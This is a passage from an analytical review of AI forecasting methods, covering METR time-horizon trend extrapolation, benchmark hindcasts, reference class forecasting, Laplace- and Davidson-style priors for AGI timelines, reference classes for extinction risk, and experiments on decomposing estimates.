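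The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to this relationship for each model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50%. They then plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gave the seven-month doubling time.

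This final step treats the trend line as fixed. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk, which starts from the latest value, forecast technology costs better on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods. The difference is small when the latest models are on the line but grows as they move away from it.

In March 2025, the time horizon was about one hour. By November 2026, 20 months later, a seven-month doubling time gives 20/7, or 2.86, doublings, and 2 to the power 2.86 is about 7. The forecast is therefore about 7 hours, and an earlier measurement gives a second check:

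| Date | Forecast, starting from 1 hour in March 2025 | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| November 2026 | 7.2 hours | Up to 27 hours, on newer tasks |

The December figure, for Claude Opus 4.5, comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the November figure and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The forecast number of hours was too low by a factor of nearly four. It was also about 13 months late, since the seven-month trend would not reach 27 hours until about December 2027.

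### What the change of tasks does to the comparison

METR has changed its tasks since the original study, so the forecast and the November result are not measured on quite the same scale. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a revision called Time Horizon 1.1 added tasks that take humans longer and removed flawed ones, and METR's estimates of the rate of progress rose. The November 2026 update then added tasks far longer than those in the original collection.

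*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) estimated how much the first of these changes stretched the scale. Across seven systems with results on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The 95% confidence interval was 1.02 to 1.39, so the stretching could be slight or substantial. At the central estimate of 1.2, a steady trend that doubles every seven months on the old version would appear to double every 5.8 months on the new one.

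Costa's comparison doesn't cover the November tasks. If those tasks stretch the scale by the same amount, and the versions agree at one hour, then the 4.8 doublings from one hour to 27 would be about 3.9 on the original scale. That would put the result at roughly 15 hours, still twice the forecast. The December 2025 result was also about twice its forecast, before either change. The new tasks may explain part of the gap, but AI progress does seem to have sped up.

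The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the successful attempts at each task and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A time horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62. Because the error would shift earlier results by the same factor, it would have little effect on the estimated growth rate, but it would make any claim about when AI reaches a particular number of hours much less reliable. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could change as well, but ErnestScribbler could not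 test this.

A rise in the growth rate is a bigger problem for extrapolation than noise, because the random walk assumes that the drift stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI systems are now speeding up AI research at the company that makes Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings as showing that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the findings are right, AI capability is now raising its own growth rate, which the random-walk model does not allow for.

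### Hindcasts of AI benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues ran one of the few hindcasts of an AI trend. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Their method resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. They assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and used the difference between the two to predict the model's score. The best models' capability had been rising in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

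Ho and colleagues then extended the trend line as it stood in September 2024 to see what someone would have forecast at the time. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult starting date, just before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it is encouraging that the trend came close. But this was one forecast of one series over about a year, whereas Farmer and Lafond had thousands of forecasts over as many as 20 years, though many of them overlapped.

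Ho and colleagues also searched for a change in the trend and found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence on its own, because when they ran the same search on artificial data with no acceleration, they wrongly found one 38% of the time. Kwa and colleagues had separately noticed that time horizons might have started doubling every four months in 2024, but the two findings draw on many of the same models.

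Extrapolating that recent, faster trend from one hour in March 2025, with a doubling every four months, gives 32 hours by November 2026, quite close to the reported 27. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of technology costs improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years. For AI, using more past data would have favoured the seven-month trend, which gave a worse forecast.

### A plateau from the same data

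Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. In the best fit, the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried such a curve and placed the inflection point far in the future.

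By one measure, the S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the time horizons themselves, which gives the few longest ones the most influence, whereas METR fitted the logarithms, so that a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as one from one hour to two. They also judged both curves on the data used to fit them. The overfitted rule that Nagy and colleagues dropped had also done well on the data used to fit it.

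Ge and colleagues offered a second model to explain the plateau, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the added ability to reason. It roughly matched METR's forecast until July 2026 and then flattened. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes Moore's law and other long exponentials in computing as the sum of many S-curves, each from a different innovation. On this view, extrapolation assumes that the next innovation will arrive on time.

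Later results have contradicted the predicted plateau. A simple S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best time horizons in June 2025 were between one and two hours, so the first curve could never have risen much above four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had passed that level by the time the preprint appeared in February 2026. The two-part model is harder to refute because Ge and colleagues said growth would continue if there were another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and someone could always attribute continued growth to such a breakthrough.

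They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they succeeded. Fifteen data points fit both a ceiling of about four hours and indefinite doubling. Forecasters face the same difficulty even with technology costs. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that several defensible models gave materially different cost forecasts even when they assumed the same rate of learning. Farmer and Lafond avoided choosing a curve for each case by applying one rule, with the same amount of past data, to every technology. An AI forecaster who tries several curves and publishes the favourite cannot assume that the error rates they measured apply.

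### How closely does the AI use resemble the tests?

The tests used the cost of a physical product, such as a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of aluminium. Nagy and colleagues included a series only if it kept the same functional unit throughout. They concede, as do Farmer and Lafond, that this rule was imperfect in practice, since a modern transistor or television does much more than an old one. The time horizon, by contrast, is a constructed measure that depends on which tasks METR selects, whom it times and how it scores the results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. An hour of work has a fixed length, but going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task isn't necessarily the same amount of improvement as going from one month to two.

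METR's series starts only in 2019, but its length is less of a problem than it might appear, because Farmer and Lafond based most of their forecasts on just six years of costs. However, forecasts based on so little data have large errors, and AI forecasters often look far ahead. In the table above, the error 20 years ahead is typically nine times the error one year ahead.

AI progress is also much faster than anything in the tests. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks. DNA sequencing was the fastest of the 53, and its cost fell by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. On the same scale, a time horizon that doubles every seven months rises by about 1.19 a year. If their relationship between speed and shocks held at that pace, which is outside the range of their data, a typical 20-month forecast from six years of data would be off by a factor of nearly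 four. The forecast of 7 hours for November 2026 would then have had a typical range of about 2 to 28 hours, which just includes the 27 hours reported.

On that reading, the miss was not very surprising. However, METR's early results lay much closer to their trend line than such large shocks would suggest. If the true shocks are small, a miss this large is evidence that the growth rate changed. We can't easily tell which reading is right from a single series, and Farmer and Lafond could estimate typical errors only because they had dozens of series.

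AI forecasters have few independent series to pool in the same way. Costa assembled 71 quantitative measurements of AI progress, 52 of which came from METR's time-horizon work. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the tasks could affect all of them. Costa also found that only seven of 62 systems had both a published estimate of training computing power and a METR time horizon. That leaves very little public evidence for testing forecasts of capability based on computing power.

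### From a time horizon to human-level AI

Many AI forecasts use a measured trend to predict something that nobody has measured. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats growth of about ten times a year in the time horizon as suggestive of AGI in about three years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The hindcasts of technology costs cannot support the step from a measured trend to AGI or superintelligence, because they tested only forecasts of costs.

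Someone first has to decide what time horizon would count as human-level, because the trend doesn't determine this. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours (a working month) around September 2027, 2,000 hours (a working year) around October 2028, and 80,000 hours (a 40-year career) around May 2030. All three dates are for tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept that rate from a person.

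The tasks are also a narrow sample of human work. METR's November update included some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models efficiently on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. That kind of training is harder to apply to work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so a trend measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on such work.

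Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own research. Naam inferred each model's time horizon from its benchmark scores and compared it with the length of real tasks that the model completed 80% of the time. The inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would only lag the benchmark by a constant 18 months or so. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, because the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolation predicted. If that continues, time horizons will take longer to double on real research work than on the benchmark, and forecasts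 of human-level AI that use the benchmark's rate will be too early.

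## How accurate is forecasting from similar past cases, and which past cases resemble AI?

A forecaster with no trend to extend can look at how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in 1979 as a remedy for overoptimistic planning. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned their idea into a routine for public works, with three steps:

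1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Kahneman's own example is a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Its members' estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

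Kahneman calls the first kind of estimate the inside view because it is based on the details of the case. The second is the outside view, which leaves out most of those details. The expert had known about the other teams but didn't use that knowledge until somebody asked about them.

### Tests on construction projects

Most of the evidence concerns construction costs. Flyvbjerg reports that final costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Because most errors were underestimates, planners could correct for them. Of 172 finished roads, 80% had overrun by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of keeping a new road within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, turning £100 million into £132 million. From 2004, the British government required local authorities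 to make such adjustments when applying for transport funding.

These figures describe past errors but don't show that the corrected forecasts are accurate. The first recorded use of the British figures doesn't show this either, because it was for an Edinburgh tram line that was still being planned and had no final cost to compare with the forecasts. The line's promoter had estimated £320 million, and consultants using the method put the 80% figure at £400 million.

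Later data allow a rough check. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, recalculated the overruns for Britain's Department for Transport from much larger classes:

| Type of project | Projects, 2004 and 2020 | Median overrun, 2004 and 2020 | Overrun that 80% stayed within, 2004 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172; 977 | 15%; 16% | 32%; 47% |
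| Rail | 46; 355 | 40%; 19% | 57%; 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34; 117 | 23%; 20% | 55%; 62% |

The medians for roads and for bridges and tunnels barely changed, but the rail median halved. The 80% figure for roads had been too low, since more than a fifth of the roads in the larger class overran by more than 32%. The figure also depends on which roads are included. For British roads alone, the newer 80% figure was 37%. This is only a rough check because the larger database grew out of the original one, so they share some projects.

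Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran a stricter test, which Oxford Global Projects summarises. They formed a reference class from three-quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects, then used it to forecast the costs of the quarter they had held back. The reference class improved on conventional cost estimates, and early in a project it was the most accurate of the methods they compared. Once the design was complete, simple regression and a kind of neural network did better, presumably because more was known about each building by then.

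Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with two standard tools. One was Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with randomly varied inputs. The other was earned value management, which estimates the final cost and duration from progress so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. According to Oxford Global Projects, the researchers tried four reference classes, and the narrowest, projects from the same company, gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

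The amount of data behind this result is less clear. Oxford Global Projects describes a test on 56 construction projects, but Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) write in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers, that the data came from one project. Both descriptions could be right if the researchers drew their reference classes from 56 projects and forecast only one. In that case, the study is much weaker evidence than a test on 56 projects would be.

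Forecasting from similar past cases doesn't always outperform other methods. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of Icelandic transport projects that found no clear reason to adopt it, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. A model that used the causes of past overruns outperformed a plain reference class on Saudi infrastructure projects. Oxford Global Projects concludes that the method outperforms others only when the projects are large and there are enough similar past projects, with 20 to 30 as a workable number. The firm isn't a neutral judge, because it holds the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's work, so the limits it reports are more believable than its praise for the method.

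Researchers also disagree about why costs overrun. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement. Love and colleagues, whose criticism Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, argue that complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error explain more, and that estimators can also be too pessimistic. This matters to anyone borrowing the method because adding a fixed percentage helps only if new estimates are wrong in the same direction as the old ones.

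### A test on political forecasts

Political events are closer to AI than roads are, because political forecasters often face what look like one-offs. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) studied 399 political forecasters, some of whom had completed a training module in probabilistic reasoning. According to Oxford Global Projects' summary, the trained forecasters were more accurate, and training explained more of the differences in accuracy than practice or cognitive ability did. Of the principles involved, using comparison classes and base rates (how often an outcome occurs in a class) contributed most.

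This is good evidence for the training but less direct evidence for comparison classes, because the module taught several principles together. Flyvbjerg describes a simpler experiment that isolates their effect better, though on a much easier question. New college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their ratings were 20% lower, though still overconfident. Both groups already knew the scores.

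### What the tests had to work with

The construction researchers had dozens or hundreds of finished cases, a reference class that most people in the industry would accept, and an outcome measured in money or months. Even with these advantages, choosing the class takes work. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes two projects similar enough to compare.

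The construction classes also paired each result with an earlier forecast, so a planner can see how wrong such forecasts usually are and correct a new one made in the same way. A list of past inventions usually records only what happened. It can supply a starting estimate, as in the curriculum story, but it can't show how far to correct the forecasts that AI researchers make now.

Flyvbjerg recommends the method most strongly for projects that are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro. He warns that similar past cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that they may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any of them. AGI would be new to everyone, and human extinction would be more extreme than anything on record.

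### Counting the years without AGI

One way around the lack of precedents is to treat each year of AI research as a failed attempt at AGI. A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past attempts and *s* is the number that succeeded. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to assuming one success and one failure before the counting began. The estimate therefore stays above zero even if no attempt has succeeded yet.

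With no successes, the chance of another failure next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To find the chance of failing in each of the next *k* years, one multiplies the yearly chances together:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *k*)/(*n* + *k* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

Everything in the middle cancels. The chance of success within *k* years is what remains, *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

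AI researchers usually date their field from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from then gives 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026, so the rule puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 10/81, or about 12%. Someone could argue that serious attempts began around 2012, when deep neural networks started to dominate the field. With that start date, there are only 14 years without AGI, and the same rule gives a chance of 10/25, or 40%, more than three times as high.

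*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) identifies a worse fault. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. Applied in 1956, it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the ten-year chance falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

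### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps Laplace's approach but replaces the 50% with a smaller chance, chosen with the help of reference classes. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, then on his preferred settings the chance of AGI within *k* years, after *n* failed ones, is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. For the ten years from the end of 2026, the formula gives:

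| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date now makes little difference, because someone who expected AGI to be very hard learns little from a few decades of failure. For the same reason, the long wait since 1956 is weak evidence that AGI is still far off. But the estimate now depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, and Davidson considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

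He uses four reference classes to narrow it down. He finds ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build the most informative of these. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. AGI may be harder, and the list leaves out fields that failed, so he cautiously supposes that such a field has a 25% chance of success in its first hundred years. Setting 100/(*N* + 99) equal to 0.25 gives his central estimate for *N*, about 300.

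The other three classes are useful mainly for checking whether that number is plausible. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130, assuming there have been exactly two such technologies. Scientists are trying to build many other transformative technologies, and it would be absurd to expect several of them in the next decade, which suggests a yearly limit of about 1/100. A survey of notable mathematical conjectures found that an unsolved one had roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year.

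The conjectures have the best data of the four, but Davidson considers them the least informative because solving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. For roads, the plentiful data was also the relevant data, but an AI forecaster has to choose between the two. Davidson describes all four arguments as fairly weak.

Counting calendar years gave Davidson about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then counted growth in research effort and in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were rising quickly, so more "attempts" fitted in before 2036, which raised the central estimates to 8% and 15% respectively. He combined the three counts using weights he set by intuition, assumed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

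Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much research was going on and that AGI had not arrived. That is a reasonable way to get a starting estimate, and he presents it as one. But anyone who quotes the 8% as a forecast in December 2026 repeats the mistake in the urn example, because they ignore the evidence they now have about what current systems can do.

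Nobody seems to have tested the procedure on other technologies, but researchers could list the ambitious goals that scientific fields had in 1950, including those they never reached, apply the formula to each, and compare the resulting probabilities with what happened. Davidson does ask whether similar reasoning would give absurd results for other technologies. That check might expose a badly wrong answer, but it wouldn't show whether events given an 8% chance happen 8% of the time.

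### Reference classes for extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff applied the method to a harder question, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. His case for trying is close to the argument under examination here: for a new problem, it seems best to use an approach that worked where people could observe the results. He gathered classes of events to which the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong and recorded how often each ended badly over fifty years:

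| Reference class | What counts as a bad outcome | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more intelligent one | The species dies out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0–58.5% |
| AI systems so far | An incident that kills everyone | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
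| Asteroids, supernovae and other known threats | Human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The averages for the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 1,200. For comparison, switching from British roads to roads worldwide raised the 80% overrun from 37% to 47%. Freitas-Groff combined and interpreted the classes in different ways and got starting estimates for extinction ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the work rough and doesn't present the numbers as final.

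Some of the spread comes from the choice of averaging method rather than from evidence. For the species class, an ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, while a geometric average, which reduces the influence of very high values, is 0.5%.

The figure for past inventions has a different weakness. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends on the starting assumptions and on how many inventions one counts. Freitas-Groff used a close variant of Laplace's rule that estimates the risk as 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless cases. Seven cases give about 6% and 81 give 0.6%, which are roughly the two ends of his range. Counting each weapon separately, instead of counting "weapons" as one broad category, makes the list longer and the estimated risk lower.

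Freitas-Groff anticipates the complaint that this turns into "reference-class tennis", with each side picking the class that suits it. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results indicates a reasonable range, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. The last point is the most convincing. People who are very worried about AI tend to have in mind what humans did to other animals, and it helps to state that comparison openly. The spread is less useful as a range for the risk itself, because it depends on which classes he included.

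### Does extinction from AI have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no usable reference class exists. They call the problem "a matter of degree, not kind" and don't claim that it is unique to AI. They write that a forecast from past cases is accurate to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the one behind the old events. Coin tosses are at the most predictable end of this scale. Car accidents are a little further along, and an insurer's estimate for them might vary by 20% depending on the data used. Political events are further still.

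Tetlock has defended forecasting from similar past cases even for political events that look unique. His example is Grexit, the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could treat Grexit as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened before.

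Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less like the past cases proposed for comparison than Grexit was like its own. The main uncertainties are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either. A forced currency change, by contrast, involves the same sorts of governments, banks and savers as Grexit would have.

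An event without precedents can still have a well-founded probability, as asteroid impacts show. Nobody has recorded an impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Doing the same for AI would require a record of small accidents and a reliable relationship between their size and frequency. Freitas-Groff tried something like this with incidents involving current AI systems and described the fit as "tenuous and poor". AI systems also become more capable over time, unlike asteroids, so a relationship found in past incidents may not hold for future ones.

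Defenders of these estimates have a sound case for writing them down, though it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Policymakers will act on some view of the risk whether or not anyone states it. Nuclear war between major powers also has no good reference class, and governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. A stated probability, even a poor one, lets others see how worried someone is and whether new evidence has changed their mind.

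A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a different point, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. The essay states that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and the essay offers no reference class for it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on one side because, they argue, people in a liberal democracy who want to limit others' freedom have to justify the numbers they rely on. That argument is about who must justify a policy, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know how likely extinction is.

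### Past technologies as a guide to AI's effects

The same two writers rely on past technologies in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies and argues that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to unfold. This seems at first to conflict with their objection to reference classes.

The two positions are compatible if each is applied only to its own question. Economists have measured several times how quickly industries adopt a new technology, but there are no past cases of human extinction. In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that past breakthroughs offer "qualitative insights" and said that forecasting AI's economic effects is more achievable than forecasting extinction. By their scale of similarity, electricity is a better guide to how firms will adopt AI than to whether people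 will lose control of it.

The comparison is harder to defend when someone uses it to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. Electricity is a good precedent if AI remains a tool that people and firms adopt at their own pace. But people who fear extinction expect AI to act for itself and speed up its own development, which electricity never did, so choosing electricity as the reference class assumes the answer to the question that divides the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the industrial revolution as a class because we can learn nothing from it about superintelligence, and the same objection applies to electricity. Even the economic forecast of "decades" is a numerical claim, though a vague one, and needs more than a qualitative comparison to support it. A handful of technologies, with AI's place among them in dispute, is a much weaker basis for a forecast than the construction researchers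 had.

### Borrowed authority

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that AI forecasters have used the evidence for one narrow method, forecasting from a reference class, to support much looser ones. Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, had summarised the research on superforecasting two years earlier and urged people to take the outside view more often. He then noticed that people also used the term for extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction, among other things. He estimated that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

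He accepts that each of these can be useful, but he objects that the good reputation of reference-class forecasting has been "illicitly transferred" to them. For example, someone who thinks AI forecasters are biased towards early dates might add ten years to a forecast and call this the outside view. The ten years comes from intuition, whereas Kahneman and Tversky based the size of their corrections for bias on a set of past outcomes.

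Kokotajlo distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, "AI is like a new intelligent species" is an analogy. Adding a percentage to it, as Freitas-Groff did, makes it easier to discuss but doesn't add any cases of a species building its own successor. Kokotajlo cites Davidson's work as an example of a real reference class, backed by data. That is rather generous, since Davidson considers his own arguments weak.

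Kokotajlo's evidence is informal, since he compiled his list from memory of hundreds of conversations. Some readers also objected to his proposal to stop using the term "outside view" altogether. One reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views valuable in practice and thought misuse was no reason to abandon it. Another said the items on the list do have something in common, because they all rely on patterns rather than mechanisms, and that using the label needn't imply that science supports the reasoning. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice sensible but stood by the original.

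None of this weakens his main argument. The loose methods may well share a style of reasoning with the tested one, but, as with Goldman's approved lists, resemblance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers have tested reference classes on roads, buildings and political questions, but those tests didn't measure whether distrusting ideas that sound strange makes forecasts more accurate.

Kokotajlo also listed the things people call the inside view, and Cotra's Biological Anchors model appears on both lists. People can classify it either way because it combines outside comparisons with a detailed model of how AI develops.

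## Does breaking a forecast into parts make it more accurate?

Decomposition takes two forms, and most of the experiments concern only one of them. Forecasters can estimate an amount, such as how much film Americans bought in a year, by multiplying the number of families by the share that own a camera and by other factors. They can also estimate the chance of an event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Biological Anchors mainly estimates amounts, whereas the best-known calculation of the risk from power-seeking AI, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, multiplies probabilities.

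### Experiments on amounts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 business students questions with known answers. (J. Scott Armstrong is a forecasting researcher, not the Armstrong who studied AI predictions.) Half the students answered each question directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the packs used per owner, and the share of film that was colour.

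The researchers measured error as a ratio, so if the right answer is 10, both 2 and 50 are off by a factor of five. Decomposition did significantly better than direct estimation in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

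The gains were largest where the students knew least, which may be promising for AI forecasting, but the improved answers could still be far off. On the hardest question, about the number of postcards sent to a radio station's contest, decomposition cut the median error in one group from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148. The researchers also wrote the breakdown for the students, while people forecasting AI have to devise their own. In a small side test, 11 students who had to do that did worse than 11 who were given a breakdown, although the difference was not statistically significant.

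MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, set out to discover when the method helps. They suspected that it works mainly for very large numbers that people are unsure about, because few people have any feel for such numbers. They mention that a misprint once gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other papers repeated it without anyone asking questions. In a new experiment, 280 people answered ten questions, either directly or in parts:

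| Question (for the US unless stated) | Correct answer | Typical error, direct | Typical error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
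| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Breaking the problem into parts improved five of the six estimates of large numbers, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It made three of the four estimates of small numbers worse. MacGregor and Armstrong call the typical gain on the large numbers "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

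The question about Argentine immigrants shows how breaking a question into parts can backfire. People disagreed as much about each part as about the final answer, so splitting the question replaced one uncertain number with several equally uncertain ones. For one part, the population of the United States, people were typically off by a factor of about two.

Decomposition also did not make close answers more common. Across all ten questions, 9% of the decomposed answers were within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% of the direct ones. The method seems to help by preventing very large errors on unfamiliar quantities.

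MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition is worth trying when the target is highly uncertain, people can estimate the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. They also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the answer, which is to ask a group of people for both direct and decomposed estimates and use the direct one if they agree on it more closely. MacGregor's 2001 review similarly recommended decomposition for highly uncertain quantities and caution when a direct estimate is already fairly certain.

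### How errors combine

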